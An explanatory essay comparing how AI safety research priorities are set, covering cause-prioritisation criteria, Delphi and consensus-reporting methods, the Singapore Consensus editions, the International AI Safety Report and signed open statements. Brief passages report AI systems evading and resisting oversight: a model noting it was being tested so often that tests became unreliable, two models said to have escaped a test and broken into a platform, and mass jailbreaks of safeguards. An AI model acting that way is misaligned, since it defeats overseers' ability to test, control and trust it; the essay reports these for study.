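# How expert consensus on AI safety research priorities is assembled and compared

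## What expert agreement on research priorities means

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Some researchers study the computations inside a model, some test whether a model could help with a cyberattack, and some protect the computers on which models run. Money and trained people are scarce, so governments, foundations, companies and students choosing a thesis topic want to know what should come first. A research priority is an area that someone judges to deserve effort or money before others, by a criterion that the person may or may not state.

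Nobody can measure in advance how much harm a line of research will prevent, so people usually rely on expert elicitation, which means collecting experts' judgments using a set procedure so the judgments can be combined. In 2025 and 2026, several groups did this for AI safety and published reports, rankings and agendas. Their results are hard to compare because people use "priority" and "consensus" in several senses each.

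### Important, tractable, neglected

*Strategic Cause Selection*, by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), sets out three criteria for choosing what to fund. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, how deeply, and how much good a breakthrough would do. Tractability is whether extra funding can bring significant progress. Neglectedness is how little attention and money the problem already gets. Tuberculosis, for example, is more neglected than cancer, because cancer kills roughly eight times as many people but attracts about a hundred times as much research funding.

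80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that gives career advice, turns the criteria into quantities that multiply:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three factors are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. When we multiply them, the middle terms cancel and leave the quantity a funder wants. Three hypothetical research areas, with made-up numbers, show how much rankings can differ from one criterion to another.

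| Research area | Value of solving it fully (arbitrary units) | Share solved if spending doubles | Current yearly spending | Value of an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding models' internal reasoning | 100 | 2% | $50 million | 0.04 |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 40 | 20% | $100 million | 0.08 |
| Securing messages between AI agents | 20 | 5% | $5 million | 0.20 |

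Take the bottom row. An extra $1 million raises spending by a fifth. If doubling the budget would solve 5% of the problem, a fifth of a doubling solves about 1%, and 1% of 20 units is 0.2. Internal reasoning comes first on importance, testing comes first on tractability, and agent messages come first on neglectedness. The last column, which combines all three, gives exactly the reverse of the order by importance. (The calculation assumes that progress rises in proportion to spending. With logarithmic returns, which 80,000 Hours thinks more realistic, all three values go up and the order stays the same.)

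A single criterion, such as tractability, can be defined in two ways. In the table, it means what a doubling of effort would achieve. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked instead about a fixed sum, $10 million over two years. If tractability in the invented areas were judged by a fixed sum of $1 million, agent messages would overtake testing, because that sum would solve 1% of the agent-message problem and 0.2% of the testing problem. A fixed sum achieves more where little has been spent before, so this version of tractability already includes neglectedness, and multiplying by neglectedness as well would count it twice.

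Few experts do calculations like these when they fill in a questionnaire, and few know how much the world spends on a given topic. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes the three criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness, for use when a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone. How much weight each proxy deserves is a judgment, so two experts could accept every number in the table and still disagree about what to fund first. Over about a decade, Coefficient Giving came to give importance more weight and tractability less, having learned that a problem that looks hopeless in year two may look manageable in year five.

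### What people mean by consensus

Suppose ten experts rank the three areas without talking to each other, and eight of them put agent messages first. This is consensus in the sense of similar answers given independently. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* gives the usual reasons for trusting such a result over one person's view: the members know different things, decide for themselves and work apart, and someone then pools their answers. Much of that trust depends on the experts' independence. If all eight had just read the same persuasive paper, their answers would be much weaker evidence than eight separate opinions.

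The same ten people may also end up eight to two after a day of discussion in one room. Discussion helps when, for example, one participant knows that a laboratory has already tried an approach and failed. But forceful speakers can also sway a group, as can differences of age, culture and seniority, though less visibly. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024) call this dominance in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide for medical researchers who report consensus exercises. Readers cannot tell from the final count which of these influences shaped it.

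Experts can endorse the same text without agreeing on the order of priorities. For example, all ten experts could sign the sentence "all three areas deserve more funding" even if five of them put internal reasoning first and agent messages last, and the other five held the opposite view. A signature shows that a person finds the wording acceptable and wants to be seen supporting it. That can be valuable politically, but it is weak evidence of what the same person would have written without a draft to respond to.

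Drafting groups often rely on the absence of objection, which is a weaker signal than explicit agreement. *Delphi*, an article on consensus methods in transplant medicine, describes consensus as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity". In the process it describes, the group considers every comment, tells each objector how it handled the objection and why, and lets members change their votes. Many groups do less, circulating a draft and keeping whatever nobody objects to. A participant may stay silent because they agree, but also because they lack time, know too little about that chapter, or think the sentence is too harmless to dispute.

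Organisers measure agreement by having everyone answer and counting the answers. A Belgian study of sedatives and sleeping pills, *Primary, secondary and tertiary prevention of long-term benzodiazepine receptor agonists use*, recorded high consensus when at least 70% of respondents chose the same category, or at least 80% chose one of two neighbouring categories such as "agree" and "completely agree". This rule measures only how much people agree, so a panel can reach high consensus that a proposal is unimportant. Schifano and Niederberger (2025) reviewed 287 health studies in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* and found that 81% defined consensus as a percentage of this kind.

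A figure such as "80% agreed" means little unless the reader knows what other answers people could have given. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison of rating scales with three, five and nine points, all with a 75% cut-off for consensus. The five-point scale produced the least consensus and the nine-point scale the most, though the researchers also counted different numbers of points as agreement on the different scales.

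### The choices behind a collective answer

Most of the evidence on how these methods work comes from medicine, where the US National Institutes of Health held its first consensus conference in 1977. AI safety researchers have only a handful of exercises to learn from. A reasonable guess is that AI experts respond to a questionnaire or a committee much as doctors do.

Measuring expert agreement requires deciding who counts as an expert. Logullo and colleagues distinguish expertise (depth of knowledge) from experience (exposure to a topic). An engineer who has run a company's safety tests for years and a theorist who has never run one might both qualify, but they may want different research funded. According to Schifano and Niederberger, mixed panels reach consensus on fewer points than uniform ones, and a panel drawn mostly from one group can lean towards that group's opinion. High agreement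 may therefore partly reflect a narrow choice of panel members.

The experts then need a taxonomy, the list of categories and items they will judge. An area missing from the list cannot rank first unless respondents may add to it. The ranking also depends on how finely the organisers divide the list. 80,000 Hours warns that well-chosen narrow problems tend to rank above broad ones. In its example, "combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. In the invented example, if an organiser split "testing models for dangerous abilities" into tests for biology, hacking and manipulation, one of the three would probably score higher than the original item.

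The outcome also depends on how the criterion is worded, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, a two-year horizon counts against research that needs longer to produce something usable. The answer format matters too, because ranking makes respondents put one item above another, whereas rating lets them give every item top marks.

Organisers also choose whether respondents see each other's views. Sharing views spreads information but also encourages conformity, and the two effects are hard to separate. Schifano and Niederberger cite a study in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's opinion when they learned that over 75% of the group already agreed.

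How research areas rank also depends on how the ratings are summarized. Suppose five experts rate one area 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 on a five-point scale, and rate another 3, 3, 4, 4 and 3. Both areas have a mean of 3.4, but the first ranks higher by the share of experts who gave at least 4 (60% against 40%) and by the median (5 against 3). A funder who likes risky projects and a funder who wants broad support would interpret these ratings differently, and a reader who sees only the means could not tell that the experts had split over only one of the areas.

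How organisers treat dissent therefore affects what a published consensus means. They can publish the spread of answers, print minority views, or remove contested items and publish what is left. Under the ACCORD checklist, which Logullo and colleagues explain, organisers should record every item they changed or dropped, with the reason and the stage. Without that record, an outsider cannot tell whether a missing topic was one that everybody thought minor or one that half the group wanted at the top.

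Five designs have come into use for AI safety, and each settles these choices in its own way.

- A consensus report is a long text that a few people draft and then revise with comments from many, as happened with the *Singapore Consensus* (2025) and its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).
- A signed statement is a short fixed text that people endorse by adding their names, as many AI researchers did with an open letter in 2015.
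- A rating survey is a questionnaire in which each respondent scores listed items once, without seeing the others' answers; O'Brien and colleagues used one to cover 105 research areas.
- A Delphi study takes anonymous experts through several rounds, in which they see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own, the method that Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, applied to AI risks with 272 experts.
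- A scoring workshop brings people together to discuss a shortlist and give each item on it a score.

### Lists that authors wrote themselves

Before and alongside these exercises, researchers who wanted to steer the field mostly wrote down what they thought needed doing. The best-known early list, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), came from six people at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It illustrates five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is faster (negative side effects), or switch off its vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). Its designers might be unable to check often enough whether it throws away things that belong to someone (scalable oversight). It might experiment by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration), or carry habits from an office to a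 factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues sorted the five problems by where the design process goes wrong: the designer specifies the wrong goal, lacks the resources to check the right goal often enough, or has the right goal but a system that learns badly. These categories don't show which problem is worst. To be included, a problem had to be ready for experiments and relevant to the leading systems of the day, but these criteria don't rank the problems either. Later critics questioned how the problems were described. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five with real cases and looked for aspects of each case that the original framing did not address.

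In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt traced earlier agendas from Stuart Russell and colleagues (2015) through the 2016 list to work on learning goals from human feedback (2018) and on AI systems that answer to several parties at once (2020). They presented their paper as a revised and expanded collection with five years of hindsight. Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on the 2016 list, so any overlap between the two papers is not agreement between two separate groups.

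By 2024 the format had grown a great deal. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) has 42 authors, sixteen in advisory roles. It sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each about the size of a dissertation. Its authorship was a deliberate contrast to the agendas of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Anwar and colleagues criticised for concentrating on directions each company already championed. A broader group of authors makes a list less likely to serve one employer, but it does not show which items each author would have put first.

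Anwar and colleagues list 18 challenges, 13 of them fully technical. They say they kept mainly to challenges that were imminent and relatively undisputed, left out speculative ones, and did not regard the list as exhaustive. These rules are sensible for an introduction to the field but awkward for setting priorities, because funders most need to know how opinion divides on the disputed topics.

There were decent reasons not to rank the problems. These papers aimed to recruit researchers, and a newcomer does better work on a problem that suits them than on whatever is ranked first. Anwar and colleagues encourage readers to pick the sections that match their interests. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* adds a more principled reason. It compares safety research to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each layer covers holes in the others. If protection works like that, the field needs research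 in several areas, and no single area should get all the funding. But a funder with one more grant to give still has to choose an area, and an unranked list doesn't help with that choice.

Co-authors would have found it difficult to rank the areas anyway. They would have had to agree on a criterion, estimate what each area costs and how much funding it already receives, and settle their differences so that the text could present a single position. None of these papers reports a procedure for doing so. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several high-quality overviews of the field existed but none tried to rank research directions explicitly. They worried that without a ranking, money and attention would go to the most visible laboratories and the prevailing approaches.

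The author-written lists nevertheless influenced later work. O'Brien and colleagues took their initial categories largely from the 2024 paper, and the organisers of the *Singapore Consensus* used it as a source for their first draft. Experts who later answered questionnaires or commented on drafts were often responding to an outline of the field that a few dozen colleagues had already written.

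## Reports drafted by a committee and revised by participants

Consensus reports begin much like the author-written lists, but the drafters then invite a far larger group to revise the text. The main example in AI safety is the *Singapore Consensus*, which has 2025 and 2026 editions.

### The first edition

On 26 April 2025 Singapore's government hosted the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. That February, at an AI summit in Paris, the United States and Britain had refused to sign a joint declaration on AI. Davies's *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* quotes Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped to write the Singapore document, as saying that Paris "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the Singapore Conference on AI's web page introducing the document,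 gives the organisers' aim as demonstrating "substantial consensus" on important research areas. The organisers were therefore looking for agreement from the start, so the finished text is poor evidence of how much disagreement they passed over.

Eight academics formed the planning committee: Tegmark; Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of the Montreal institute Mila; Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley; Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing; and Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Five writing coordinators worked on the text, including Tegmark and two people from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency.

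The committee based its consultation draft mainly on the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence on AI risks that Bengio chairs. The drafters also used 13 other documents, including agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. The organisers sent the draft to everyone attending the meeting. More than 100 people from 11 countries came, and participants gave feedback in writing and in person. After several rounds of revision, the organisers published the text with a list of contributors, who had taken part as individuals, not as representatives of their employers.

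The drafters sorted technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment covers ways to find out how much harm a system could do. One example is the uplift study, which compares how well people carry out a task such as a cyberattack with and without an AI system's help. Development covers building a system, from specifying what it should do to verifying that it does it. Control covers managing a system once it is running, including monitoring, off-switches and watermarks that identify AI-generated pictures. Research on AI policy is out of scope.

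A typical entry is one paragraph long. In the one on off-switches, for instance, the drafters explain that shutdown is difficult when a system runs in many places at once, or when it is doing something critical like driving a car and another system would have to take over. Such entries describe the work to be done but rarely cover what it would cost or how many people already do it. An exception is the entry on model organisms, which are simplified AI systems with a deliberate flaw that researchers use to test whether a safety method works. In that entry, the drafters cite a survey that found the area underrepresented.

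The drafters also marked some topics as "areas of mutual interest", meaning work that rivals would gain from sharing. These topics include risk thresholds and records of serious incidents. The drafters compare this to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. A government can use the label to see where cooperation should be easiest, though that may not be where research is most needed.

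### What changed in 2026

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) prepared the second edition in much the same way. The committee, now called a steering committee, kept its eight original members and grew to 14. The newcomers included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body; Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab; and Lee Wan Sie of IMDA, who had been a writing coordinator the year before. Three lead writers, Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, headed a writing team of seven. Casper and Mindermann had also coordinated the first edition.

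This time the drafters updated the 2025 text and sent it to the committee and all participants. They again revised it over several rounds, using written comments and discussion at a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May. (IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* gives the dates as 17 to 19 May.) More than 100 participants from 13 countries attended, and the new edition appeared in July.

The most visible change is a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures and misuse that nobody prevented. The drafters promoted it because incidents had multiplied over the year, which they took as a sign that prevention alone was not enough. Several other topics moved, grew or shrank.

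| Topic | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience | One paragraph, under control | One of four main areas |
| Tracking how AI models and content spread through society | Under control | Under societal resilience |
| Open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) | Part of the section on robustness | A section of their own |
| Interaction among several AI agents | Part of the section on testing | A section of its own, plus part of the section on testing |
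| Systems with guaranteed safety | A section of their own | Part of the section on verification |
| Corrigibility (making a system accept correction or shutdown) | One paragraph | No entry |
| Model organisms | A section of their own | No entry |

Part of the new area is older material under a new heading. For example, work on tracking AI-generated content previously belonged to control. The idea of a fourth area may also come partly from the International AI Safety Report. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to that report, had already presented societal resilience as the last of four layers of defence, after training, deployment and monitoring. Casper and Mindermann also worked on that supplement, so the change does not show that people in Singapore arrived at the idea independently.

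The drafters explained why they had added societal resilience, but not why corrigibility and model organisms no longer had their own entries. Participants may have come to think these topics less important, or the drafters may just have needed the space. The ACCORD checklist would have required a reason for each change.

The 2026 edition also singles out three problems as critical in light of the past year:

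- Misuse is growing, especially cyberattacks and sexual imagery made without consent. The drafters want research both on preventing it and on coping with it.
- Open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, by the drafters' estimate, and users can remove their safeguards.
- Some AI systems resist oversight. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that Claude Opus 4.6 remarked so often on being in a test that the tests could not give reliable evidence of how it would otherwise behave. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, which makes the supervision itself harder for people to check.

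A note for policymakers narrows the list in another way. Under seven headings, such as child safety and cyber misuse, it lists the research directions that "experts judge most urgent". The main report has 21 sections at its most detailed numbered level, and the note refers to 16 of them. It omits the five on truthfulness, interaction among agents, quantitative safety guarantees, the inner workings of models, and infrastructure for agents (though part of the last topic appears under another section's number). The drafters do not explain which experts judged urgency, or how. An official could reasonably conclude from the note that experts consider the study of models' inner workings less urgent than the filtering of training data, and perhaps they do.

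The second edition comes with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act with little supervision. Its ten principles include giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The writers looked for practices that several sources had adopted or recommended independently, and took these as signs of convergence. This is arguably better evidence than comments on a draft, since building a practice into a product takes more effort than endorsing it. The writers still call their findings exploratory, because the field is young and the convergence is limited.

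### What the claim of agreement rests on

Neither edition reports a vote on any item, a ranking of the items, or a list of who objected to what. The 2025 drafters name the Delphi method among the techniques AI risk assessment should borrow from other fields, but do not report using it on their own list.

In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report a "high level of expert agreement on research priorities" across companies, countries and institutions. They repeat the claim in the conclusion but add that not all contributors agree on how best to prioritise the research objectives. The two statements are compatible only if "priorities" means topics that deserve more work, in no particular order. A funder who reads only the summary could easily think the experts also agree on a ranking.

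Neither edition reports how many participants commented, what they asked for, what the drafters refused, or whether the contributors approved the final wording, all of which a reader would want to know to judge the claim. The drafters also don't explain how the organisers chose the participants or how many people declined an invitation. They do document that more than 100 people with very different employers had several chances to object, and they print those people's names. That is decent evidence that the contributors found the list acceptable, but little evidence of what experts who were not in Singapore think.

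Some of the agreement would have been hard to avoid. For example, the 2026 drafters call for new benchmarks that give a useful signal about the most advanced systems, which hardly anyone would oppose. A statement tests agreement only if a reasonable expert might reject it, such as "Benchmarks should be funded before interpretability." Both editions contain almost no comparisons of this kind.

The text includes doubts about particular topics but does not record who raised them or how many people agreed, so each could have come from one drafter or sixty participants. In 2025 the drafters wrote that mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model represents and processes information internally, gave researchers a unique way to assess what goes on inside it. In 2026 they wrote that it was unclear how much practical value these techniques added. They also warned that scalable oversight,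 in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones, could increase risk if developers used it to build systems that humans cannot reliably monitor.

### How drafting settles a dispute

Drafters can often find wording that people on both sides of a dispute will accept. In the 2025 edition, for example, the drafters quote the International AI Safety Report on how experts disagree about whether AI systems will escape human control within the next several years: some find this implausible, some think it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. The drafters concluded that the field needs better methods for assessing the risk. A sceptic and a pessimist can both accept that, each expecting the results to prove them right. They would still divide a research budget very differently, since someone who finds loss of control implausible would presumably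 spend little on preventing it.

The drafters also use definitions to work around some disagreements. Researchers use "alignment" in several incompatible senses, so the drafters mostly adopt a working definition, which is "making AI behave as intended". They add that the definitions in their glossary apply only to the document and may be no better than other people's.

Leaving out AI policy probably helped as well, because it let the drafters avoid questions on which governments and companies are likely to clash, such as what the law should require of developers. The wording of a heading can also matter. In 2025, one section was about the "AGI and ASI control problem", which refers to AI that matches (AGI) or far exceeds (ASI) human abilities. The corresponding section in 2026 is about controlling and evaluating "highly capable AI systems", a phrase readers can accept with fewer assumptions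 about how capable AI will become.

This is not dishonest. Negotiators in other fields do it routinely, and it lets people work together when their differences would otherwise stop them.

### Who decides in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report also combines a small writing team with many commenters, but it has clearer rules about who decides. It originated at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the work, and the first full report came out in January 2025.

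The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes the procedure for the first report. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. Each country that attended the summit nominates a member of an Expert Advisory Panel, as does the United Nations. The panel meets at least twice and comments on drafts. The chair tries to bring its members to a consensus, decides if that fails, and has the final say on scope and wording. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final version cannot block it, but may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), which officials updated in July 2025 with the second report in mind, still gives dissenters this option.

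More than 30 people wrote the second report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The panel, which included nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, gave technical feedback only. The writers had full discretion over the content and used comments where they thought it appropriate. They state in a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. This makes clear that the writers are responsible for the text and that being named in the report does not imply endorsing it.

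This report is also an evidence review, which sets out what researchers have found, while the Singapore editions are research agendas, which propose what researchers should do next. In the *Second Key Update*, Bengio and colleagues describe an exercise in which a crowd of volunteers tried to get round the safeguards of AI models and succeeded more than 60,000 times. They add that attackers who get ten attempts still succeed about half the time. Other researchers can check such statements against the data. The 2026 Singapore drafters cite the same exercise and name better training against such attacks as a research priority. Data alone could not confirm that it should be a priority, because that depends on how much harm the attacks do, whether the training would work, and what else the money could fund.

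The difference affects how writers can handle disagreement. Under the 2024 rules, the evidence review must show where experts agree, and where and why they disagree, but must not recommend policies. Its writers can describe opposing views without choosing between them. Agenda writers have to end with recommendations, which gives them more reason to play down disagreements. Each main part of the Singapore editions refers to the matching chapter of the International AI Safety Report, so readers may think the review's evidence also supports the agenda's priorities, when it mostly supports the description of the problems.

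### The case for drafting together

Participants who comment on a draft can change the list of research priorities. They can propose merging two items that they think are the same problem, whereas questionnaire respondents usually have to rate both. They can also point out missing topics, and with more than 100 readers from universities, companies and governments, the drafters have a fair chance of hearing about most of the gaps.

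IMDA officials argue in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that the result gives countries a shared research plan and a common vocabulary, which governments, such as those in South-East Asia, can use to coordinate their work. They call it a living document that will change with the technology and further comments. The 2026 edition partly supports this, since the drafters reorganised the text within about a year.

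The method's greatest success may be the range of people it attracted. The 2025 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2026 people from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei joined them. Lan Xue, quoted by Davies, called the first edition a promising sign in a time of geopolitical fragmentation. A government that wants to fund research on a topic such as incident reporting can now cite a text with contributors from both American and Chinese institutions.

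These people would probably have found a ranking harder to endorse. An employee of one laboratory might hesitate to call a competitor's favourite line of research unimportant, and an official might need permission from a ministry. If so, the vagueness about priorities is one drawback of including them.

### Objections and replies

Inclusive lists tend to be longer than any participant wants. Suppose 100 participants discuss 20 topics, each would fund only five, and their choices are spread evenly. Every topic then has 25 supporters (100 × 5 ÷ 20). A drafter who keeps every topic with that much support will publish all 20, four times as many as any participant would have chosen. Drafters have a reason to keep them all, because cutting a topic disappoints 25 people and keeping it adds only a paragraph. The 2025 drafters write that they tried to be inclusive of suggestions for research topics,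 so their list may well have grown in a similar way.

A defender can reply that a broad list is useful as a map of the field, and that safety requires several layers of protection. The drafters also singled out three problems in 2026, but those problems are very broad. The research they propose against misuse alone draws on three of the four main areas, so a funder with a limited budget would still have to make most of the choices.

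The people who write the first draft also have more influence than those who comment on it, because they choose the headings and decide which comments to accept. Both editions include some of the committee members' own work. One example is Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would estimate whether another AI's planned action is dangerous and block it if so. Another is a method for measuring the reliability of chains of AI supervisors, from a paper that Tegmark co-wrote.

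This is weaker evidence of undue influence than it looks, because the committee members are prominent researchers whose work would probably appear in any broad survey of the field. The topics they favour can also lose space between editions. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, with others, co-wrote a 2024 paper on AI with guaranteed safety. The subject had its own section in the 2025 edition but only part of one in 2026, with a remark that current methods are not practical for the most advanced systems. Either the commenters objected or the drafters changed their minds.

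Readers could judge such influence more easily if they knew the drafters' interests. Tech Policy Press made this point about a new United Nations expert panel in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, and recommended itemised disclosure for each member. The European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change collects such declarations confidentially, and a standing committee reviews them. The main Singapore reports give most contributors' affiliations but no declarations of interest.

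It is also unclear what a contributor has endorsed. A name on the Singapore list shows that the person took part, but they may approve of the whole text or disagree with half of it. This is a looser commitment than signing a fixed statement, where the signatory has at least seen the exact words. Requiring contributors to approve every sentence would plausibly have kept away people from rival companies and governments, but the organisers could have stated what the names meant without asking for anyone's approval.

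The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026) carries a notice that the text represents a broad consensus among the members and that no member is expected to endorse every point. The notice does not identify which points have less support.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a stricter procedure for the UN panel. An advisory council could amend the draft if two-thirds of its members approved the change. The council would aim to adopt the final report by consensus, with a two-thirds vote as the fallback, and dissenting opinions could be recorded in notes. If the Singapore organisers had published votes of this kind, readers could have seen which topics had almost unanimous support and which passed narrowly, but some company and government participants might not have attended.

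## Short statements that experts sign

Signing a short statement takes minutes, whereas contributors to the *Singapore Consensus* had a long document to read and comment on. A few people write the statement, persuade some well-known experts to sign, and publish it with the signatories' names. They may then open the list to others, who can accept or refuse the wording but not change it.

The open letter of 2015 grew out of a private conference on AI held in Puerto Rico that January by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. As Ó hÉigeartaigh reports in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the participants came away with a set of research priorities on the technical, legal and economic problems that AI raises. By 11 January more than 70 researchers had signed a letter calling for such work, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust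 AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre. The signatories included all three founders of DeepMind. The list has since grown to 11,251 signatures.

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls for "expanded research" to make increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial. The signatories say that people can pursue concrete research directions today, and they refer readers to an attached document for these. That document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), has "priorities" in its title, but its abstract describes the contents as examples and cautions against treating them as an exhaustive list. The examples come from fields as different as economics, law and computer security.

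A signatory therefore supported more research of a very broad kind without having to say what should come first. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) both signed, and they have since argued in public about whether advanced AI is dangerous at all. The published list gives signatories' names and jobs but has no space for reservations.

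### Why vaguer texts collect more names

Signatories have to accept every clause, so each added claim can only shrink the pool of people willing to sign. Suppose 1,000 researchers receive a draft, and 900 accept that AI could become dangerous. Of those 900, 600 also want governments to prepare for a slowdown, and 100 of the 600 want the slowdown now. A statement with only the first claim can collect 900 names, but adding the other two reduces that to 100. Replacing "will" with "may" enlarges the pool, because people who merely can't rule something out can sign along with those who are certain of it.

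The best-known short text is the *Statement on AI Risk*, released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short to avoid disagreement among the signatories, according to a news story carried by techyes. This worked, and the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named as signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, together with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Experts and other public figures could submit their names through a web form, and the organisers decided which ones to publish.

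The 2015 signatories recommended research without ranking it. The 2023 signatories placed the risk from AI among the world's most serious but named no research. "Mitigating" that risk could mean laboratory work on controlling AI, a licensing law or a ban on building the most powerful systems. "Alongside" also leaves open whether AI deserves more or less attention than pandemics.

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a slightly longer text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatories. It came out days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The signatories write that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems could then improve faster than people can understand or control them. They want the US government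 to support international cooperation on "technical and governance tools" that could let the world deliberately pace such research, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The text circulated before publication, and 1,134 people had signed it by launch day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

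In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi attributes much of the letter's success to its wording. The drafters asked for preparation rather than action, so people who think a slowdown is premature could sign. They wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and did not spell out how bad the worst outcomes might be. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom thezvi quotes, went through the text clause by clause and found most of it too soft. For example, he argued that a newspaper reader will probably take "address emerging risks" to mean models that escape from tests, while a signatory may be thinking of machines that replace humanity.

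Soares would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. thezvi prefers that version on its merits but thinks many of the signatories would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it. If so, the list is long partly because of the ambiguity Soares dislikes, and nobody can tell from it how many signatories share his reading.

The request for research is equally open-ended. "Technical tools" might include ways for one country to check what another's computers are doing, but the signatories name no method. thezvi mentions one candidate from MIRI, a finding that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the operator reports enough detail. An inspector might be able to use this to confirm that a company ran the model it claimed to run. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta who signed, commented that the idea of pacing needed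 much more clarity.

### Voting on the text first

The Future of Life Institute let participants in its next large conference, held at Asilomar in California, shape the text before anyone signed it. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the process. The organisers condensed views from existing reports on how society should manage AI into a list of principles. They surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the list. At the conference, small groups discussed each principle and sometimes wrote rival versions of it. The organisers then asked all attendees how far they supported each version, and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them backed.

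One of the 23 principles concerns research funding. As quoted in a legislative resolution on LegiScan, it calls for investment in AI to be accompanied by funding for research on its beneficial use, including questions in computer science, economics, law, ethics and social studies. It doesn't specify amounts or rank the fields. A rule requiring 90% support tends to remove claims that put one field first, though such a principle might have passed.

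The 90% rule also doesn't guarantee that anyone supported all 23 principles. With 100 voters, up to ten could reject each principle, which allows 230 rejections in total, enough for every voter to have rejected two. If each principle had exactly 90% support and the objections fell at random, only about 9% of voters would have supported the whole list (0.9^23 ≈ 0.089). The real share was probably much higher, because objections tend to come from the same few people and some principles must have passed easily. The organisers' account doesn't give the percentage for each principle or list the principles that failed. Gizmodo reported that discussions at the conference were often contentious, so the failed principles would show where opinion was divided better than the 23 published ones do.

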